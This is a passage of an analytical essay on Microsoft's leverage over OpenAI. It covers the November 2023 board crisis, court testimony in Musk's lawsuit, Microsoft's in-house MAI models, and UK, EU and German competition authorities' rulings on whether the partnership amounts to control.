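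Microsoft seems to have influenced the choice of directors without deciding it. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, and most of the people Microsoft's executives recommended never did. Microsoft had itself suggested Gordon, so rejecting him did not overrule anyone at OpenAI. The messages don't show whether Greene would have become a director if Microsoft had liked her. Still, Altman wanted Microsoft's agreement. When he proposed a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor, he asked whether the Microsoft executives could "live with it", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

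The outgoing directors formally appointed the first new board, according to Taylor's testimony in Luciano-Adams. They won some concessions. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until 2024, and he accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

### Nadella's account

Nadella said in court that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology but no control over the company. GeekWire reported his testimony that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views on directors, and that the board could have ignored his views. He also denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

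In an interview during the crisis, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). When Musk's lawyer asked him about the interview, Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology. "Below" meant computing, "around" meant the API, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. He said customers were asking whether everything would stop working if OpenAI disappeared, and he wanted to reassure them.

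Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who also worked for Musk, understood the remark very differently, testifying that it meant complete control and calling it "terrifying" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, earlier in the same live blog).

Nadella was right that Microsoft did not formally control OpenAI. If it had, it would not have learned of the chief executive's dismissal only a few minutes before he did. But the board could also have ignored 747 employees, and practical leverage depends on how much damage ignoring them would have done. The three layers Nadella described would have kept Microsoft's AI products running through a long dispute, but they don't establish whether Microsoft could also have continued OpenAI's research.

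GeekWire's account of the messages contains no threat by Microsoft to withhold servers or money, but Altman and the directors already knew that OpenAI depended on both.

### Why did the board reverse itself?

There are three main explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's offer gave employees somewhere to go | The directors resist threats to resign until the employees can move together, and then cite the offer as a reason to settle |
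| Loyalty and money would have been enough | Employees threaten to leave before they know about the offer, and the board would have given way without it |
| The board failed to explain itself or prepare | People who might have supported the dismissal turn against it because of how the board handled it |

Toner's testimony most directly supports the first explanation. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission, "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had a reason to emphasise outside pressure rather than the board's own mistakes, but a text message from the time fits her account. When Altman asked whether to send the employees' letter, Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors did not care if everyone quit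 and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi".

If Murati was right, a threat that OpenAI's staff would leave for different places was unlikely to work. A threat that they would follow Altman to Microsoft was much more serious, because he could keep developing AGI there without the non-profit's supervision.

The timing gives some support to the second explanation. Brockman, Pachocki and other researchers had resigned by Friday night, before Nadella mentioned his idea to Altman. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and that some were talking about starting a new company. Microsoft therefore did not start the revolt. Employees could also have gone to Google or Musk's xAI instead of Microsoft.

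Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was reportedly preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The threat to the sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back whether or not Microsoft offered them jobs. It gave them a weaker reason to resign, because anyone who left would normally lose their unvested shares. Microsoft's plan to match those shares would have offset much of that loss.

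Employees also give up less by leaving if almost everyone else is about to go, because their shares may soon be worth very little even if they stay. This could have made the threat believable without Microsoft, as long as the employees trusted each other to carry it out. The messages and testimony don't show how many signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because their colleagues had. Sutskever said he was not worried that Saturday about losing his own equity, but he was not a typical employee.

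Plenty of evidence supports the third explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and told the court that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". He had not checked Murati's claims with the other people they concerned, and as far as he knew, none of the directors had either. The board did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before it voted. Employees later complained that the board had given them no written evidence despite many requests, and Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from it.

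Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was perhaps the board's worst mistake. She had provided much of the case against Altman, but the directors gave her less than a day's notice and apparently did not make sure she would defend his firing. Toner said Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner also said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati thought the board had not followed a process that could be trusted, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

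But a better explanation might not have saved the decision. Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons for the dismissal better than anyone, and both signed the letter. According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. More evidence about Altman's conduct would not have removed that fear, though a permanent chief executive whom the researchers trusted might have.

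Better preparation would also have been risky, because the directors would have had to tell more people beforehand, and Sutskever thought any warning would let Altman stop them. Nadella complained that someone on the board should have called him first. If someone had, he might have helped keep staff from leaving, but he might also have warned Altman.

The three explanations together account for the outcome better than any one does alone. The revolt began without Microsoft's offer, and it probably spread so far because the board was badly prepared. The offer then took away the directors' best remaining option, letting the employees leave. The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the other two, because it depends mainly on Toner's recollection and Murati's description of what the directors thought. The employees might have won without Microsoft, perhaps after a longer fight.

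### What the offer changed for the board

In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the directors' disagreement payoff was how well the non-profit's mission would fare if they refused to reinstate Altman.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. A non-profit whose purpose is to make AGI safe and beneficial can reasonably prefer no company to one it considers dangerous. But after Microsoft's offer, if the board refused to reinstate Altman, the same people might build the same technology under him at Microsoft.

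Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors give a score of 100 to an OpenAI that keeps its staff under a new chief executive. They give 55 to Altman's return under a compromise board, 50 to the staff scattering to many companies, and 20 to the staff moving to Microsoft together. If they refuse to reinstate Altman, they get either the 100 or one of the last two scores, depending on whether the employees carry out their threat:

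| Situation | Chance that staff leave | Average score if the board refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer from Microsoft | 50 percent | 75 | Refuse |
| The threat is more believable, but staff would scatter | 80 percent | 60 | Refuse |
| Staff would go to Microsoft, but the threat is no more believable | 50 percent | 60 | Refuse |
| Staff would go to Microsoft, and the threat is more believable | 80 percent | 36 | Reinstate Altman |

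In this example, the directors give way only when the offer changes both how likely the staff are to leave and where they would go. Toner described both effects in her testimony.

The second explanation is also hard to rule out because the result depends on how the directors scored the staff scattering. If they had scored it at 30 rather than 50, an 80 percent chance of mass resignation would have lowered the average to 44, and they would have reinstated Altman without any offer from Microsoft. The offer mattered most to a director who, like Toner, was relatively willing to let OpenAI collapse.

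Microsoft had good reasons to settle too. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have cost it about $25 billion and disrupted the research it was paying for. It might also have drawn scrutiny from competition authorities, because hiring almost all of a company's employees looks a lot like a merger, as Meyer (2023) argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* the day after the crisis ended. Altman's return gave Microsoft most of what it wanted for far less money. This helps explain why the directors could still obtain an investigation and keep D'Angelo on the board, even though their alternative to settling had become so poor.

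Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's employees was more believable than its $25 billion cost suggests. Drawing up papers for a subsidiary did not commit Microsoft to spending that much, because the papers were cheap and easy to abandon. But if the employees were leaving anyway, Microsoft would have wanted to hire at least the best researchers before Google did. The board only had to believe that Microsoft would hire enough of the 770 employees to give Altman a new lab.

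### What the court decided

Musk's lawyers used the messages about directors to argue that Microsoft had influenced the non-profit's board despite having no formal role on it. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two of Musk's claims against Microsoft but let a third go to trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). The third claim was that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty by OpenAI's leaders. The ruling did not establish that Microsoft had done so, because a judge at that stage must interpret the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains.

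The jury rejected Musk's case on May 18 after deliberating for about two hours. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, or therefore on whether Microsoft had helped them.

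Musk had sued in August 2024, nine months after Altman's dismissal and return. The jury found, however, that the three-year period for suing had begun before August 2021, more than two years before those events. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Musk would have to overturn the finding about the deadline before any court could decide whether Microsoft had done anything wrong.

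## Could an investor rebuild the lab's capabilities itself?

In the week of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Satya Nadella said in On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to continue both the research and the products, and could keep innovating "without a blip". In 2026 he testified that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core development to OpenAI and depended on it heavily.

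A cloud company that says it can do without its partner may mean that it can keep running the models it already has, train a successor, or keep up with the best labs year after year. Running existing models brings in money during a dispute, but to leave the partnership for good, the company would eventually need a successor. Customers who want the best model will stay only if the company also keeps up with the best labs.

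### What Microsoft had in November 2023

| Ingredient | What Microsoft had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | OpenAI's released models, already running on Azure | A finished successor |
| Research methods | A licence, and engineers working alongside OpenAI's | Experience of leading OpenAI's kind of training run |
| Staff | Infrastructure engineers and its own research division | The researchers who had made GPT-4 |
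| Compute | All the servers OpenAI rented | Enough to run two large programmes at once |
| Data | Its search engine's copy of much of the web | OpenAI's future user data |
| Legal permission | Rights to use OpenAI's models | Freedom to pursue AGI alone |
| Customers | Businesses using Azure and Office | ChatGPT's users, who had accounts with OpenAI |

Nadella's claim was strongest for existing models. He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", saying, for example, that its engineers tuned the small programs that run calculations on the chips and built the tools and infrastructure. People who do that work can keep a finished model running. If OpenAI had gone bankrupt, US law would generally have let Microsoft keep using technology it had already licensed.

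The same examples are weaker evidence that Microsoft could have trained the next model, because someone still had to decide what to train and how. Nadella partly conceded this when he told Swisher that losing many staff always carried risk, and that in the end "it's about the human capital of any organization". He also said Microsoft had the people, but when he said so, the company was offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. The size of that offer suggests Microsoft could not easily have replaced them, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft lacked good researchers, because part of the aim was to keep OpenAI's staff away from competitors.

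Nadella's later testimony about computing contradicts the interview less than it seems to. He called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door", GeekWire reported, because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Microsoft therefore couldn't run a full-scale rival programme while OpenAI was using the servers. If OpenAI had collapsed, those servers would have become free, and Microsoft would have had enough compute to replace it.

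Microsoft's legal permission had a similar weakness, because the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 imply that Microsoft could not pursue AGI alone before then. If OpenAI had survived the crisis with a small staff, it could have sued Microsoft for breaking that limit. If OpenAI had collapsed, whoever wound up its affairs would have had to decide whether to enforce the limit.

Nadella's phrase "without a blip" also doesn't account for how long it would take to train a successor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Microsoft's AI products earn $10 billion a year on a leading model. If the model never improves, they earn $10 billion in the first year, $7 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third. Microsoft would lose almost no earnings if its team trained an equally good successor within a year, but if the team took three years, it would lose $9 billion in addition to the cost of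 training.

OpenAI's researchers could probably have trained a successor much faster than Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft's threat to train one was therefore believable mainly if those researchers were willing to join Microsoft, and most of them had just signed a letter saying they might.

### Why Microsoft had not built its own

Some of Microsoft's leaders had wanted the company to develop AI in-house. Before the first investment in 2019, Bill Gates thought it should do that rather than bet so much on OpenAI. He was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", according to Nadella's deposition, which GeekWire read among the court exhibits.

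Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in a June 2019 email to Nadella and Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

Microsoft was already one of the world's richest companies and had a large research division, so money alone doesn't explain the gap. Nadella said he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches at the time. Others at Microsoft had been less impressed, including Harry Shum, who led its AI research. He wrote in early 2018 that he had seen no immediate breakthrough on a visit to OpenAI a year earlier. A company that follows Gates's advice has to pick the right research direction itself, and Microsoft might have spent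 its first billion dollars on a different one.

The choice then became harder to reverse, because Microsoft's own teams couldn't practise training large models on the chips it gave to OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers gained that experience instead, though Microsoft got rights to the results.

### Inflection and the first MAI models

Microsoft started building a stronger team of its own four months after the crisis. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff of Inflection, the AI lab the two men had co-founded. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

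The Inflection deal cost less than 3 percent of the estimated cost of hiring OpenAI's staff, and Inflection's models were not at the frontier. But it showed that Microsoft was willing to hire most of a lab's staff without buying the company, as it had offered to do with OpenAI in November. It also made later threats more believable, because Microsoft had already paid for a team before it needed one in a dispute with OpenAI.

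Microsoft took until August 2025 to release a preview of its first large in-house language model, MAI-1, which it trained on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. LMArena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, ranked it 13th for text at its launch. Nearly two years after Nadella's interview, Microsoft still couldn't have replaced OpenAI's best model with its own. But this doesn't show how fast Microsoft could have moved in an emergency, because it had much less reason to hurry while it had OpenAI's models to sell.

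The October 2025 agreement removed the restriction on Microsoft pursuing AGI. The agreement's compute thresholds apply only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP, so Microsoft has a legal as well as a commercial reason to develop its own methods.

In June 2026, Microsoft released seven new models. "We train from scratch," Suleyman wrote in Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*. He said Microsoft had built every component itself, did not distil other labs' models, and was aiming for "long term self-sufficiency". If he is right, these models fall outside the compute limits, and Microsoft can keep them after its licence to OpenAI's technology ends. OpenAI could still argue that engineers who had spent years around its methods were using some of those methods.

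MAI-Thinking-1 was the most capable of the seven for difficult problems. It has a trillion parameters, or weights, and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft trained the underlying model on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The Stack quotes Microsoft describing the data as public and licensed material written by people, with no text from language models added. Microsoft had therefore found enough data for a large model without OpenAI's help.

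A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, the first stage of training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Microsoft was therefore still training models well below the scale of the largest training runs.

MAI-Thinking-1 was good but not at the frontier. The Decoder (2026) put it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone had been able to download since December 2025. Customers who wanted the best available model could not use MAI-Thinking-1 as a substitute for OpenAI's latest.

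### Replacing the easy work first

Microsoft doesn't need a frontier model for everything, because most requests in an office program are routine and a smaller model trained for that program can often handle them at a lower price. Microsoft AI reported in *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (July 2026) that its model in Excel was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" and cheaper to run. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that the company had begun moving some features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own.

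Suppose Microsoft pays OpenAI and Anthropic $1 billion a year for answers in its office software, and its own models can handle the easiest requests, which account for 60 percent of that spending, at half the cost. Microsoft would save $300 million a year and still buy answers to the harder requests from the labs. It would also need the labs less in the next negotiation, although it cannot yet do everything they do.

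Microsoft made bolder comparisons in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that its coding model, MAI Code 2, delivers 98 percent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. Microsoft is comparing its own product with its rivals', and a small difference in an average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks. A customer whose agents work alone for a day might pay more for the better model. Even so, the results suggest that Microsoft has gone well beyond replacing the labs' models for simple spreadsheet requests.

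### How close is Microsoft to the frontier?

Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, on October 15. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. It is a base model, which means it has been through only the first stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems or work as an agent.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that Microsoft's new base model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing used for OpenAI's model. He said the private comparison relied on technical information that Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. 凤凰网科技 relayed his remarks from a Business Insider story in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026).

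That access matters for bargaining even if Microsoft used none of OpenAI's methods to train the model, because Microsoft learned from it how good a replacement had to be and how much computing OpenAI had needed. A rival without such access would have to guess. Suleyman was also speaking to his own staff, which may have encouraged optimism. But he had a reason for restraint, since Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion and criticizing OpenAI's models could lower its value.

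A more public comparison followed in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's results, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Microsoft replied with a score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). The other figures below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

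| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44 percent |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |

The last column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do. Small differences between these probabilities can go with large differences in ability. GPT-4's score and 0.76 are 0.15 apart, and Microsoft's model has covered about three-fifths of that distance.

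Suleyman described the score as "in the same ballpark" as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a more cautious claim than he had made to his staff. The two comparisons may have used different text, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither covers the later stages of training, so a company could match OpenAI's base model and still end up with a worse agent.

A cloud company that tries to match its partner's current model may finish after the partner has released a better one at a lower price. By the time Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol twice. The newest version scored 5 points higher on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) and cost 64 percent less per task.

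The gap was still far smaller than it had been a year earlier. Microsoft was comparing its Excel model with GPT-5.6 on July 23, so it took at least 12 more weeks to announce a comparable base model. Many business customers can tolerate a delay of a few months. The delay is more serious if progress is speeding up, and OpenAI's figures show a steep acceleration in 2026.

Compute remains a difficulty for Microsoft. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella described linking data centres in different states so that they could all work on one training job. But in June, Fortune (2026) still listed limited data-centre capacity and reliance on OpenAI among Microsoft's problems. Microsoft's own models compete for chips with paying customers, the largest of which is OpenAI. In an August interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency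 as a "long-term mission".

### Another lab is a quicker replacement

A cloud company that loses one lab's models can also buy another's. Microsoft began offering Claude in its Copilot assistant in September 2025, and agreed two months later to invest in Anthropic. If OpenAI had then refused to renew an agreement, Microsoft could have moved many of its customers to Claude within weeks, without training a model itself.

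Claude makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but not on outside labs in general. Anthropic could charge more if it knew that Microsoft had no alternative. Even when Microsoft's own models are not the best, they limit how much either lab can demand for work that all three companies' models can do.

Amazon has followed a similar path with different partners. It announced its Nova models in December 2024, less than two weeks after promising Anthropic another $4 billion. Its newer model, Ergo, was the best American model with downloadable weights in December 2026. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models.

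Ergo could replace Claude for some of Amazon's customers, but six months is a long delay for those who want the strongest coding agent. Since April 2026 Amazon has been able to sell them OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists AWS as one of the places where customers would get that model. If Anthropic makes a demand, Amazon's best response is therefore to turn to OpenAI's models. Google is in a stronger position than Amazon or Microsoft because its own Gemini models already compete with Claude at the frontier.

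According to the FTC study, at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to developing its own model, while executives at one company saw no sense in paying for both a partnership and a model of their own. The "bridge" description fits Amazon or Microsoft better than Google, which already had Gemini.

A partner that is developing its own models needs the lab less every year, so the lab should try to settle the most valuable terms early. If the partner decides not to fund its own models on top of the lab's, it stays dependent, but it may try harder to control or buy the lab because it has no alternative.

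Starting late is also risky for the cloud company. At least one respondent wrote in internal documents that only a few companies would be able to surpass the best models of the time. A provider that believed this could not safely wait for a dispute with the lab before hiring researchers.

### Can the labs replace the clouds?

The labs, in turn, can threaten to build the data centres and chips they now rent. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. The next month, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company.

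The main obstacle is money. OpenAI has described Stargate as a $500 billion plan for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Microsoft's entire spending on property and equipment in its last fiscal year would pay for about 2.3 gigawatts. A lab would have to borrow most of the cost or persuade partners to pay it, and would then owe lenders and builders instead of a cloud provider.

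A lab can build its own data centres in stages, as Microsoft is doing with its own models. OpenAI can bargain over its next Azure order without replacing all the servers it already uses, as long as it convinces Microsoft that it could place that order elsewhere. A half-built data centre of its own is good evidence of that. It helps less when OpenAI needs servers urgently, because Microsoft knows the building won't be ready for a year or more.

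Designing a chip gives a lab less independence than owning a data center, since TSMC would still have to make the chip and somebody would have to house it. It mainly helps the lab bargain with Nvidia and with cloud companies that sell their own chips, such as Amazon with Trainium. The lab could also find it harder to move if it tuned its models so closely to its own chip that they ran badly on others.

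Owning servers would not replace the cloud companies' marketplaces either. Even if Anthropic ran every model in its own buildings, it would still need Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or a much larger sales force, to reach many of the customers who buy Claude through those marketplaces.

### Which threats were believable, and when?

| Threat | November 2023 | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
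| Microsoft keeps selling OpenAI's existing models | Believable | Believable | Believable through 2032 |
| Microsoft trains a useful successor | Believable if many of OpenAI's researchers joined it | Doubtful, given its contract and its early models | Believable |
| Microsoft keeps up with the frontier alone | Doubtful without those researchers | Not believable | Possible, but not yet shown |
| Amazon replaces Claude with its own models | Not believable | Not believable for difficult work | Believable for some work |
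| A lab replaces its cloud providers with its own data centres | Not believable | Not believable, though plans had begun | Believable for part of its computing |

Nadella's 2023 claim was therefore accurate about products but exaggerated about research. The exaggeration made little difference to OpenAI's directors, who had more reason to fear losing their researchers to Microsoft than to fear that Microsoft could manage without those researchers. The same claim would have been much weaker against a lab whose staff were loyal to its board.

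By the end of 2026, Microsoft had the team, the data and the legal freedom it had previously lacked, but it had less reason to break with OpenAI completely. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and would lose a great deal if OpenAI failed. A sudden break would hurt both companies, so if Microsoft threatened one, OpenAI could reasonably doubt that it would follow through.

OpenAI has good reason to expect Microsoft to keep moving work to its own models, one feature at a time. Microsoft saves money on each change even if OpenAI concedes nothing, so it doesn't need to make threats. OpenAI can slow the process by cutting its prices or by keeping its models far enough ahead of Microsoft's that customers notice the difference.

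## Do competition authorities treat these deals as control?

Elon Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI, but European competition authorities had already examined the question. An authority can block or change a deal under merger law only after showing that the deal counts as a merger. That is easy when one company buys all of another's shares. When a cloud provider takes non-voting shares, rents out servers and licenses models, officials must decide how much influence these arrangements give it in combination. If the influence falls short of the legal test, they cannot act under merger law, even if the deal harms competitors.

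### Three levels of control in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control:

| Level | What the investor can do | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's commercial policy | A veto, a board seat, or a supply contract the company depends on |
| De facto control | Decide that policy without a majority of votes | A shareholding or a dependence so strong that the investor's wishes prevail in practice |
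| Controlling interest | Outvote everyone else | Most of the voting shares |

Commercial policy here means how a company behaves in its markets, including its strategy. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, but each level covers a wide range. An investor can therefore go from slight to very strong material influence without creating a new merger for the CMA to review.

The deal must also meet one of two size tests in the UK. Either the target company's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in the 2024 cases, or the two companies must together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service there. The CMA has four months to act, starting from the merger or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later.

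### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began investigating Microsoft and OpenAI on December 8, 2023, less than three weeks after Sam Altman's return. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. This helped Microsoft, because by 2023 it was too late for the CMA to review the influence acquired in 2019. The CMA had not investigated at the time because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. Only an increase from material influence to de facto control would have counted as a new merger.

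OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of Microsoft using that hold. The CMA blacked out most of the details. OpenAI had a reason to deny its dependence at first, but by then it was trying to loosen its contracts, so it had a reason to stress that dependence.

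The CMA examined whether Microsoft had influence over OpenAI through its funding and voting rights, through compute, and through IP. Microsoft had only limited voting rights and could not appoint directors, but internal documents showed that it had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. OpenAI also argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights, presumably the veto, to gain more influence during the restructuring. But OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft by raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, partly from new investors, and by arranging $4.4 billion of bank credit.

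Exclusive supply of compute let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. The CMA redacted its description of Microsoft's conduct, but found that the conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA thought Microsoft could still exert a high degree of influence through compute after giving up exclusive supply of new capacity in January 2025.

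The evidence on IP resembles the later dispute over Windsurf. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The project did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product with OpenAI's API. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. Microsoft also pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 to compete for Microsoft's business customers.

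The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. It thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives had also played important parts. It found very little direct contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's directors, and concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. The officials had read both companies' internal documents from the time, so their findings are useful support for Satya Nadella's later testimony.

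The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in March 2025, and it relied particularly on changes the companies had announced six weeks earlier. It did not rule separately on whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI in 2023 or 2024, when Azure was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud. It also wrote that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

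The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover was too low for a merger review, and officials found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25 percent. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, had argued that such a share was implausible because the CMA had counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the general AI models on which other products are built.

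Amazon had the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, and it had a non-exclusive licence to use Claude in its own services. The CMA wrote that such rights, together with supply and distribution agreements, could contribute to material influence in certain circumstances.

Google's rights were similar, but in its case the CMA reached a conclusion. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains why it found no material influence:

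- Google's shares carried no votes, its convertible notes would turn into more non-voting shares, and it had no seat on the board.
- Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's.
- Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from many investors.
- Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and officials found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

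Using several suppliers therefore protected Anthropic legally as well as commercially. The CMA noted that influence could still exist without exclusivity, so the internal documents mattered too.

Both decisions predate almost all of the $276.2 billion that Anthropic has promised its cloud providers. Anthropic's growth has also made it harder for a new deal to avoid review. The UK turnover threshold for review rose to £100 million in January 2025, but that is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If either investor made a new deal that might increase its influence, the CMA would probably have to decide the question it left open about Amazon.

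### The European Union and Germany

The EU's merger rules require control, so material influence is not enough. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024), then the EU's competition commissioner, said officials had studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI closely even before Altman's dismissal and had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

Civil society groups disagreed. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership* argues that the leadership struggle and the exclusive terms strongly suggested "decisive influence", the EU's legal standard for control, and that calling the deal a partnership should not let it avoid scrutiny. The groups were right that the label doesn't determine whether a deal gives control. But they had to judge from public events, and the CMA's later account of the internal documents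 supports the Commission's conclusion better than theirs.

German law has a lower bar, called material competitive influence. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, published *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The authority dated the start of Microsoft's influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. OpenAI did too little business in Germany in those years for the authority to review the deal. By 2023 it did enough, but the authority found that Microsoft's influence had not deepened.

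| Review | Influence the law required | Finding | Why there was no merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Microsoft–OpenAI (2023) | Material competitive influence | Present since 2019 or 2021 | Too little German business then, and no greater influence later |
| EU, Microsoft–OpenAI (2024) | Control | No control | Influence below the legal test |
| UK, Amazon–Anthropic (2024) | Material influence | Undecided | Too little UK business |
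| UK, Google–Anthropic (2024) | Material influence | No material influence | Influence below the legal test |
| UK, Microsoft–OpenAI (2025) | De facto control, since the earlier influence was too old to review | High material influence, no control | No step up to control |

The authorities that examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI largely agreed about it, although they applied different legal tests. None found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and both authorities whose laws cover a lesser degree of influence found that Microsoft had it.

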